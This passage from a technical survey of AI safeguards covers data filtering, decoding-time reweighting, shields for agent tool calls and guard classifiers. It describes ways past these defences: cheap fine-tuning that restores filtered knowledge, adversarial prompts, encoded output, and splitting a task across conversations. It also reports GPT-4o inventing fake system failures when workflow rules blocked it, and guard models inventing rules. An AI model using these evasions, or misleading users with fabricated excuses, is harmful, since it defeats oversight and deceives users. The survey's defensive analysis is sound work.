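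O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of such a filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, removing text on dual-use biology from the data for some of them. To reduce the compute the filter needed, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, so string matching alone decided more than 90% of cases. A small classifier then read the remaining documents and kept the harmless ones, using 0.83% as much compute as the training itself.

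The stronger of the two filters removed every document that string matching had flagged, without using the classifier. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. The original test is a poor measure because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested the models without showing the options side by side. In this harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

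Filtering also withstood tampering better than earlier methods. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on dangerous text, and a few hundred training steps usually undo safeguards added after pre-training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful material, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

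Overcoming this resistance costs little, however. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50, and that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering worked better in larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained only 36% of the normal improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of it for other proteins. Yet fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the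 largest model.

Two other studies from 2026 tried to make recovery harder. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which the researchers either replaced with a placeholder or left in the text without training the model to predict them. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

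In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also interleaved normal training with steps that deliberately made the model worse at medical text. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical articles. The experiment does not show that this factor carries over to the models of O'Brien and colleagues. If it did, a $50 attack on them would cost about $1,000, which would deter a casual user but hardly an organised group.

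A user or a search tool can restore missing knowledge without fine-tuning by putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage that contained each answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from doing so, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers see an advantage in this weakness when a company runs the model behind its own interface, because the company could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users.

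Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical tokens slightly reduced performance in biology but not in more distant subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists cybersecurity as an unsolved case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. It also suggests that models might infer dangerous facts from harmless documents that a filter rightly keeps. In biology, there is some evidence that filtering does not remove all harmful knowledge. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes joint research with Scale AI and others in which such knowledge could persist in the hidden layers of filtered models, where common techniques recovered it.

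It might also be harder to train a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with placeholders probably learned to recognise unfamiliar text, which is enough for refusing a whole field but not for treating two removed fields differently.

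### Changing each token as the model writes

Reweighting during generation does not change the model's weights. At each step, the main model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a second component scores each token by where it is likely to lead, and the software multiplies each probability by its score and renormalises. Researchers developed the basic methods between 2020 and 2023, mostly to make small models less toxic.

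GeDi adjusts the main model's token probabilities using a small language model trained on text in which each example begins with a code for "toxic" or "non-toxic". At each step, GeDi runs the small model once with each code and gets two probabilities for every candidate token. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text is non-toxic if that token comes next. GeDi then multiplies the main model's probability for the token by this estimate, raised to a power that sets the strength of the intervention.

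DExperts replaces the coded model with two small models, an "expert" trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. The new probability of a token t is

π′(t) ∝ π(t) · ( π₊(t) / π₋(t) )^a

where π₊ is the expert, π₋ the anti-expert and a the strength. Suppose that the main model is equally likely to continue with "mix" or "consult". The expert gives them 10% and 90%, and the anti-expert 80% and 20%. With a = 1, "mix" gets a factor of 0.125 and "consult" a factor of 4.5. After renormalising, the probability of "mix" is 2.7%.

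Controlled Decoding, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, is closer to the formula for π*. It adds a value function V, trained to predict the average reward of the complete response from the part written so far, and multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/β). The exact factor would be the average of exp(reward/β) over the possible continuations. If half the continuations are harmless (reward 0), half are harmful (reward −1) and β = 0.25, the exact factor is about 0.51, while Controlled Decoding uses exp(−0.5/0.25), or about 0.14. It therefore steers away from risky beginnings much sooner, including those that could still have led to a good answer.

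The early methods were slow and made the text less natural. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model*, measured GeDi on versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Generating 50 tokens took 0.98 seconds with GeDi and 0.12 seconds without it. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, rose from 5.6 to 28.96 with GeDi and to 69.30 with CriticControl, a related method. Any method that makes a model choose less likely words raises perplexity, but a fivefold rise suggests that the text also became less fluent.

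The proportion of computation added depends on the size of the helper models. Two small models add little to the computation of a very large one, though they still have to run before every token. Dong and colleagues instead reduced the number of interventions. Their system compares candidate continuations with examples of forbidden text, rejects those that are too similar, and checks less often while the text stays far from the examples. Checking selectively cut running time by at least 24% compared with checking at every step. Because the system rejects candidates outright, it is closer to a harm classifier built into generation than to graded reweighting.

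Newer methods often change the model's internal activations, which it uses to compute the token probabilities. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that pushes the activations towards safe content for each category of harm. *ALTSTEER* keeps the model's refusals but steers their wording towards explanations and useful alternatives. This applies the idea behind safe-completions without retraining the model.

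### Choosing among whole answers

Best-of-N sampling scores only complete answers, so it doesn't have to estimate where an unfinished response will lead. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The main model needs no further training, and each answer stays as fluent as the model wrote it. But the method takes N times the generation work and N scoring passes, and it rules out streaming. The model can generate the answers in parallel, so the delay may grow much less than the compute.

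If the reward model detects every harmful answer, the user gets a harmful answer only when all N answers are harmful, which has probability pᴺ. The table compares this probability with the graded weight exp(−4) from the earlier example.

| Harmful answers from the original model | After the graded weight | After best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 14% | 19% |
| 99% | 64% | 85% |

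Best-of-16 does far better on the ordinary prompt and somewhat worse on the jailbreaks. It can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, so if only 1% of the original answers are harmless, no more than 16% of the final answers can be harmless.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* tested best-of-N on a safety dataset and a summarisation task, and found that it came close to the highest reward any method could reach at the same divergence from the original model. Better reweighting algorithms could therefore add little on that measure, and improvements have to come from a better reward model or less computation.

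### A theorem about chosen prompts

The odds example assumed that an attacker can find a prompt that raises the probability of harm to 90%. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such prompts exist under certain conditions. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

π = α · π₋ + (1 − α) · π₊

where π₋ is badly behaved, π₊ is well behaved, and α is the initial share of the bad source. Alignment training makes α small. The theorem needs three assumptions:

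- α is greater than zero.
- The bad source stays bad after any prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1 for the behaviour of a sentence, its average is never above some negative number γ.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. If the bad source writes a text, each further sentence is on average more likely under π₋ than under π₊, by more than κ on a logarithmic scale.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues like the bad source are

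α / (1 − α) · π₋(s) / π₊(s)

An attacker who writes sentences typical of the bad source multiplies these odds by roughly exp(κ) or more with each sentence. However small α was, the odds eventually favour the bad source. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour below γ + ε, for any small positive ε, with a length of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / κ sentences.

For behaviours such as disagreeableness in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and κ at 5 to 20. With values of 18 and 5 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed prompt is 4.3 sentences long. If further training multiplies the odds of the bad source by exp(−4), as in the earlier example, the prompt grows by 4/5 of a sentence. Stronger reweighting lengthens the prompt in proportion to the exponent, because each sentence the attacker adds cancels a fixed amount of the exponent.

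Best-of-N sampling adds only log(N)/κ to the length of text an attacker needs, which is about half a sentence for N = 16 and κ = 5. Fixed instructions at the start of the prompt help more, because the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies.

Wolf and colleagues checked the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract its bad source, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and fed the copy's sentences to the original. After about three sentences, the original began to behave badly too. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also found that κ was about five times as large in the aligned model as in the model before alignment, and they conjecture that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to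 trigger.

The theorem's assumptions can be challenged in several ways. Any model can be split into two sources in theory, for example by dividing its training data, but it is much less clear that a real model contains a source that stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. Wolf and colleagues leave this question to future work, and their experiment shows only that a stand-in for such a source behaves as predicted.

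The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, so it applies better to insults or hostile opinions than to weapons instructions, where the attacker needs a long, correct answer. A prompt cannot elicit a recipe the model never learned unless the attacker supplies the missing knowledge. Filtering the training data is therefore a partial answer to the theorem for harms that depend on rare knowledge, but not for harms that need only ordinary language.

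Limiting prompt length could also help in principle, since it takes a longer prompt to get harmful output from a better aligned model. But the prompts guaranteed to work are only a few sentences long, and even shorter ones may work, so a limit that blocked them would also block many ordinary requests.

The theorem covers the model and best-of-N sampling, but not a system that can withhold every answer. Best-of-N has to return one of its N answers, even if all of them are harmful. A developer could instead return a refusal whenever the best answer scores below a threshold, and the theorem would no longer apply. But the protection would then come from giving low-scoring answers a weight of zero, and it would be only as reliable as the score. Some decoding methods come with their own claimed guarantees, which also have to rest on something stricter than a graded weight.

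## Hard shields that enforce explicit rules

A hard shield gives forbidden outputs and actions a weight of exactly zero, so no prompt can raise their probability. This requires a rule precise enough for a program to check. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. A learned controller is usually too complex for such a proof, but a small program that checks its actions may not be. Shield synthesis produces such a program. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shield synthesis to agents that learn by trial and error. They credit the original idea to earlier work by Bloem and others.

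### Computing a shield

The method covers safety rules, which forbid something bad from ever happening. If an agent breaks such a rule, there is a definite moment at which it does so. The construction has four steps:

1. Write the rule as an automaton, which is a finite set of states with arrows showing how each event leads from one state to the next. One state means that the agent has broken the rule.
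2. Write a second automaton that models the environment. It can be coarse, but it must include everything that the real environment might do.
3. Combine the two into a game between the agent and the environment, and compute the states from which the agent can always keep the rule. Start with all states in which the rule still holds. Delete any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
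4. In each remaining state, forbid every action that might lead outside the set.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also defines a safe state as one from which the agent has a strategy that satisfies the rule whatever the environment does.

Suppose an office assistant may not send a file before a reviewer has approved it. Approval covers only one version, so any edit cancels it. To send the file, the assistant puts it in an outbox. The mail server sends it at the end of the assistant's next step, and nobody can recall it. The assistant can also edit the file, wait, or ask for approval if the file doesn't have it yet. The reviewer may approve or decline. Apart from the final states, in which the file has left, there are four combinations:

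| File | Outbox | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Empty | Edit, ask for approval, wait | Put in outbox |
| Approved | Empty | Edit, put in outbox, wait | Nothing |
| Approved | Holds the file | Wait | Edit |
| Not approved | Holds the file | (deleted state) | (deleted state) |

In the last row, the assistant has not broken the rule yet. But if it edits or waits, the server will send an unapproved file, and if it asks for approval, the reviewer may decline. Every action might lead to a violation, so the computation deletes this state. Each of the other three states has an action that keeps the assistant within the set, so the computation stops there.

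The shield therefore forbids putting an unapproved file in the outbox, although this action breaks no rule by itself. A check at the moment of sending would come too late, because the assistant could no longer stop it. If the assistant could recall files, the deleted state would be safe and the shield would allow it.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank. Its valve lets in up to two litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The level must stay below 100 litres, and three seconds at full flow add six litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Even this small problem leads to a game with 602 states.

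The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent always has at least one permitted action, and that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

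A shield's safety proof depends on its model of the environment. If the model assumes that only the assistant edits the file, but a colleague changes it after approval, the shield will let an unapproved version out. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game as soon as the environment does something the model excludes, so the guarantee covers nothing after that point.

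In a partly random environment, every action may carry some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses the lowest achievable probability of disaster and a threshold that the user can vary. In one of its examples, an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. The software can generate the environment model automatically because the whole world is a small computer program, whereas an office or a conversation is much harder to model.

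### Masking tokens and checking tool calls

For a ban on exact strings, the environment is simple because only the model adds to its response. The software tracks how much of a forbidden string the text already matches and masks any token that would complete it, meaning it removes that token from the model's options. Another token is always available, so the software only needs to look one token ahead. It has to compare characters instead of tokens because a model can often spell the same word with different tokens. As in the earlier example of the word "bad", masking distorts the probabilities of the permitted responses.

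Enforcing a data format can require more planning. If a response must be valid JSON, a common format for structured data, and stay within a length limit, the software has to make the model close its brackets before it reaches the limit.

A simpler filter searches the finished text for entries on a blocklist or for a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row, and blocks the response if it finds one. It works with any model because it doesn't need token probabilities.

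Tool calls suit shields because they have a fixed structure. An agent writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software can check the call before carrying it out, so a blocked call has no effect on the world.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built such a shield for agents that have to follow written procedures. In their running example, a company's travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking, and forbids flights under 500 km. It allows business class only for urgent trips with no economy seat available. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into two kinds of rule. Rules about the order of calls use temporal logic, in which a simple version of the file rule would be

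¬send W approved

Sending is forbidden until approval comes, and stays forbidden if approval never comes. A solver checks rules about arguments, such as the booking class, and can also suggest permitted values.

An assistant can obey the file rule by never sending anything, so MENTOR tracks obligations, such as completing a booking, and prevents the agent from ending the task while one is open. In the main tests, this block ended after 25 tool calls. MENTOR computes in advance which calls are unsafe in each situation and which would make progress.

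MENTOR can pass this information to the agent in two ways. The prompt shield blocks an unsafe call and returns a message that quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call. The token shield also changes the model's probabilities while it writes a call:

- p′(t) = 0 if token t can lead only to forbidden tool names, or would complete a forbidden argument
- p′(t) = p(t) + η · b if t continues a call that makes progress
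- p′(t) = p(t) otherwise

The software then renormalises the probabilities. Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5, while b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent fails to make the suggested call. Suppose the model gives 90% to a token that begins two forbidden booking calls, 6% to one that begins the distance check, and 4% to the rest. Masking alone would raise the distance check to 60%, and adding the boost raises it to 93%. Of the two, only masking forbids anything, because the boost is a form of graded reweighting. Every finished call still goes through the rule check, because two arguments may each be permitted but break a rule together.

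### How well MENTOR worked

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on tasks from three benchmarks. They ran each task five times and counted the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. On two sets of tasks from the AgentOrca benchmark, 51 in banking and 39 in healthcare, the results in per cent were:

| Agent | Bank: no shield | Bank: prompt shield | Bank: token shield | Health: no shield | Health: prompt shield | Health: token shield |
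|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37 | 80 | 63 | 23 | 92 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 82 | 74 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 90 |

The three small models improved greatly, while the gains for Qwen3.6 were barely larger than the statistical error. On a harder benchmark, MANTRA, the prompt shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23% to 26% on the retail tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

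The prompt shield did better than the token shield throughout the table, but with Llama 3.1, the token shield did better on all four sets of MANTRA tasks. In one task, the agent had to check an inventory before giving a patient food. With the prompt shield, it did not follow the shield's suggestion and repeated the blocked call. The token shield prevented it from writing that call, so it checked the inventory and completed the task. But the token shield needs access to the model's probabilities, has to match each model's format for tool calls, and can slow generation.

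Suggesting a permitted call seems to matter a lot. In one task, a user asked for a business-class flight that the manual did not allow. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason. AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules but suggests no alternatives, blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and five runs ended without any flight. MENTOR instead suggested the same booking in economy. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row because it misread a rule about confirmation.

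The clearest evidence that a shield enforces its rule comes from a benchmark that Anand and colleagues left out of their main results because its scoring was faulty. Agents had to look up details such as a patient's insurance status and use them to register the patient, but the scorer never checked that the registered details matched the ones looked up. For unshielded Qwen3, they did not match in 68% of the runs counted as successful. With the prompt shield, none of the runs counted as successful had a mismatch, because one of the shield's rules blocked it.

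That rule compares two stored values, but many others depend on free text, which MENTOR uses a language model to turn into facts the rules can use. In the file example, this model would have to classify "Fine by me once you fix the table" as approval or not. When Anand and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 in this role with open-weight models that had no special training, success over three runs fell from about 80% to below 10% on one set of tasks. A fine-tuned model with only four billion parameters reached 60% to 68%. Success also depended on which model translated the manual into rules. On another set of tasks, Qwen3 succeeded on 64% with rules written by Claude Opus 5 and on 34% with rules written by Qwen3.8.

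The check is exact, but its inputs come from models that make mistakes. The tests also contained no attacks. A manipulated document that causes the labelling model to wrongly mark a file as approved by a reviewer might get past the shield without breaking any formal rule.

Strict rules can lead an agent to invent excuses when they stop it from helping the user. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, tested GPT-4o as a bank employee whose workflow rules blocked what the user wanted. As long as the agent could admit this, drop its role or refer the user elsewhere, it invented no system failures in 360 turns. The researchers then removed these options one by one. In six of eight long, high-pressure sessions, the agent made up technical problems, such as a delayed transfer between two nonexistent computer systems. The workflow rules could not catch these excuses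 because they controlled only the agent's actions, not its text. The test used one older model under deliberately extreme conditions, and some of its instructions encouraged such excuses. Still, the result is a good reason to let a blocked agent tell the user which rule is stopping it.

### Near-certain safety during generation

A guarantee for free text would be more valuable, and Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, claim one for their system InferenceGuard. They give each response a safety budget d, from which every token subtracts a cost of zero or more. Leaving out a discount factor, the remaining budget after t tokens is

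z_t = d − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_t)

If the remaining budget z_t falls to zero or below, the response incurs an infinite penalty. Any policy that gives such responses a positive probability therefore has an infinite average penalty. So if some policy has a finite average penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. This is stricter than the limit on average harm in Safe RLHF.

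The proof covers the ideal policy, which InferenceGuard only approximates. The language model writes several candidate continuations, a small network estimates which will stay within the budget, and the software continues from the best ones. The share of responses that stayed within the budget was 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training.

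Even the ideal policy would be safe only according to the cost function. In these tests, the cost function was another language model, trained to recognise harmful text, which both guided the search and scored the results. If it assigns a low cost to a dangerous answer, both the search and the evaluation treat that answer as safe. InferenceGuard is therefore closer to a harm classifier than to a hard shield, because its zero weights come from a learned score. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, so the results provide little evidence about prompts designed to mislead the cost model.

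### Why there is no complete rule for harmful meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a better rule cannot, in general, replace the learned score. They distinguish syntactic filters, which look for patterns such as listed words, from semantic filters, which judge meaning.

Part of their argument concerns computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a program runs a calculation and deletes the user's files if the calculation ends. A filter that recognised every harmful program, and no harmless ones, would have to work out, for every such calculation, whether it ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

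Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply in practice, since real computers have limited memory and models write texts of limited length. The theorem also rules out only a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction. An operator could still block every program that the filter cannot prove harmless, though this would also block a lot of useful code. Nor does the theorem apply to most harmful text, such as a recipe for poison, which is not a program and may be hard to recognise for other reasons.

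The other impossibility result does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose the user and the model share a reversible code. Any permitted text stands for a forbidden one under some such code, and a filter that sees only the output and doesn't know the code cannot rule this out. If the filter has to treat an encoded harmful text as harmful, it must block everything or nothing.

The result assumes that the model can apply any encoding it is given. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes in such tasks, but that tools for running programs would help. This obstacle has probably shrunk since then. Giving the filter more information is a better defence, because the user usually has to explain the encoding in the prompt, where an exchange classifier can read it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters, and they did not consider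 filters that read a model's internal activations.

In the worst case, understanding the instructions for a code can be as hard as understanding a program, but a filter can flag coded text without understanding it. An operator can then block unreadable output, which inconveniences the few users who have a good reason to want it.

Another of their attacks works against both shields and classifiers. A user divides a harmful task into harmless parts and asks for each part in a separate conversation. Every answer obeys the rules, so the filter blocks none of them. The user must know how to divide the task and combine the answers, so the attack is more useful to an expert than to a novice. In the most extreme version, a user can extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, even if the filter permits only two different outputs. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 requests,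 which an operator should notice.

The theorems prove that some disguise will always work against a filter, but they do not establish how long it takes to find, which could be ten minutes or a thousand hours. That time matters more to someone choosing a filter than whether perfect filtering is possible.

### Where shields fit

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating harmful output as a computer security problem, for example by limiting which tools and data untrusted users and documents can reach. Hard shields are good at limiting access because the rule concerns an action that the software can observe. They are also good at enforcing formats and blocking exact strings in a response. For each use, the table gives an example and one harm that the rule does not cover.

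| Task | Example of a rule | What the rule does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Send files only to addresses in the company directory | Sending a confidential file to the wrong colleague |
| Data formats | Every order contains a product number and a whole number of items | Ordering 500 items instead of 5 |
| Exact strings | Never output this password | Spelling the password out with a space after each letter |

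An operator can often close such gaps with another rule, such as a maximum order size, but it is not obvious what rule would make open-ended advice safe. Whether "take two more tablets" is dangerous depends on the drug, the patient and how many tablets the patient has already taken, so a rule that checks only the words would treat a helpful answer and a fatal one the same way. An operator could restrict the model to answers that experts have approved in advance, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model would then work like a large lookup table. That may be acceptable for questions about a pharmacy's opening hours and return policy, but not for a general assistant that people ask about their symptoms.

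## Building a separate harm classifier

No checkable rule separates helpful advice from dangerous advice, so a harm classifier has to learn the difference from labelled examples. Most current classifiers are guard models, language models fine-tuned to judge text instead of writing it. To build one, a developer writes usage rules, collects or generates examples, labels them, fine-tunes a model on them, and converts the model's output probabilities into a score.

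### Rules, examples and labels

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the early steps in detail. Its usage rules name eight kinds of harmful content, such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation. A ninth category, jailbreaks, applies only to prompts. A company that installs the model also adopts these categories, including one for false claims about governments and historical events.

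The rules also have to describe what is allowed. Sharma and colleagues wrote two lists for their chemical-weapons classifiers. The restricted list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most dangerous chemicals, and evading controls on them. The permitted list includes school chemistry and cooking, but also making a fake ID and planning an assassination. The last two are harmful but outside the classifiers' scope, and without such examples the classifiers might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal. Adding training data generated from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that scores ordinary chemistry too high needs a higher threshold to limit false positives, which lets more attacks through.

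The Qwen Team assembled 1.19 million examples, nearly half of them in Chinese or English. It generated prompts by giving a language model a category and a keyword, and it paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form. For example, it paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier would not learn to flag the word "make". Harmful answers are harder to get because safety-trained models rarely write them. The Qwen Team therefore used a base model, and Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. Sharma and colleagues then removed any remaining refusals and created more examples by translating the rest, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

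Labelling a million examples by hand would take too long, so the Qwen Team let several of its own models vote. It checked the result against a small set that people had labelled, using the F1 score, the usual measure for guard models:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The voted labels had a precision (the share of flags that are correct) above 0.9, which is good, but the classifier can still learn from the incorrect flags.

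Other disagreements come from the rules themselves. To find these, the team split the data into halves and trained two classifiers on one half, one with extra safe examples, which make a classifier more permissive, and one with extra unsafe examples. The team ran both on the other half, labelled an example "controversial" wherever they disagreed, and then repeated the process with the halves swapped. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

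### From an answer to a score

Mistral, a French AI company, released a guard model called Shieldstral in July 2026. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shieldstral* how it turns a yes-or-no answer into a score. The model reads a question and a text, and then computes a raw number, called a logit, for each token that could come next. The software keeps only the logits for "yes" and "no":

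s = exp(z_yes) / ( exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no) )

The classifier's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives 6% to "yes", 2% to "no" and the rest to other words, the score is 0.75. Mistral's default threshold is 0.5, but an operator can set any other because the score is continuous.

Shieldstral's input consists of an instruction that sets how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to classify. Because the question is part of the input, an operator can change the usage rules without retraining the classifier. Different services may need different rules, since text that is normal on a tool for cybersecurity research may be harmful on a service for people in a mental health crisis.

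A classifier could ignore the question and answer "yes" to anything unpleasant. To prevent this, Calvi and colleagues paired the same text with different questions when training Shieldstral. They had a language model rewrite a safe text so that it fell into one harmful category but not into a neighbouring one. A text about a kidnapping, for example, would get "yes" for a question about kidnapping and "no" for one about physical assault. These rewrites supplied about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples. Most of the others came from public safety datasets, with their labels converted into answers to yes-or-no questions.

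The researchers tested the effect on a separate set of categories that did not match the training categories one to one. Training on public data alone gave an F1 score of 61.1%, adding the rewritten texts raised it to 84.4%, and averaging the weights of several versions of the model raised it to 88.7%. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 63% of the test items were violations, so a classifier that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 score of about 77%, higher than the model trained on public data alone. Recall shows the improvement more clearly. The model trained on public data caught 46.0% of violations and the final one caught 85.7%, with about the same precision.

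### Fixed categories, written rules and streaming

Meta's Llama Guard (2023), an early guard model, labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe according to a fixed list of categories learned in training. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who describe IBM's own filtering system in *OneShield*, criticise Llama Guard because its dependence on its training data limits it in specialised fields. Performance with a fixed list can also be uneven. In tests by Calvi and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 (2025) had the highest F1 score of ten models on texts that promote suicide, 97.8%, but scored 0% on kidnapping. The test puts such models at a disadvantage, however, because both texts in a pair are harmful and only one fits the question.

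OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, reads the operator's rules each time it judges a text, so the operator can change them in minutes. It writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules the operator never supplied. OpenAI also gave the models several sets of rules at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts, the smaller one on 43.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%. This is a strict measure because a model that is right 86% of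 the time on each of five independent rules gets all five right only 47% of the time. Still, an operator should not assume that a written rule will work as intended without testing it on examples.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also finds models like gpt-oss-safeguard too slow and costly to run on all traffic, so it uses smaller classifiers to select which content its internal version of the model checks.

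Guard models that need the complete response cannot stop a harmful answer while the user is reading it. The Qwen Team therefore made two versions of Qwen3Guard. The generative version writes out a verdict on a complete prompt or response. In the streaming version, two small classification layers judge the text after every token, one for safety and one for the category of harm (*SalamahBench*, 2026). The Qwen Team reports that the streaming version is only modestly less accurate than the generative one.

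A classifier that checks a streamed answer at every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the standard scoring rule, which counts an example as unsafe if the classifier flags it at any token. If the chance of a false alarm were 0.01% at each token and the errors were independent, a harmless answer of 500 tokens would be flagged 4.9% of the time. Errors at neighbouring tokens are probably strongly correlated, so the real increase would be smaller, but long answers are still more likely than short ones to be flagged by mistake.

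Developers now also build guard models that judge an agent's whole series of actions and tool results. *UniGuard* (2026) uses one such model, AgentDoG, as a baseline alongside chat classifiers and models that take written rules as input.

### What benchmark scores leave out

These are average F1 scores, in per cent, from the Qwen Team's own tests in English. The last row is calculated from the team's results for individual benchmarks.

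| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, better mode on each benchmark | 89.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, always strict | 85.6 | 83.6 |

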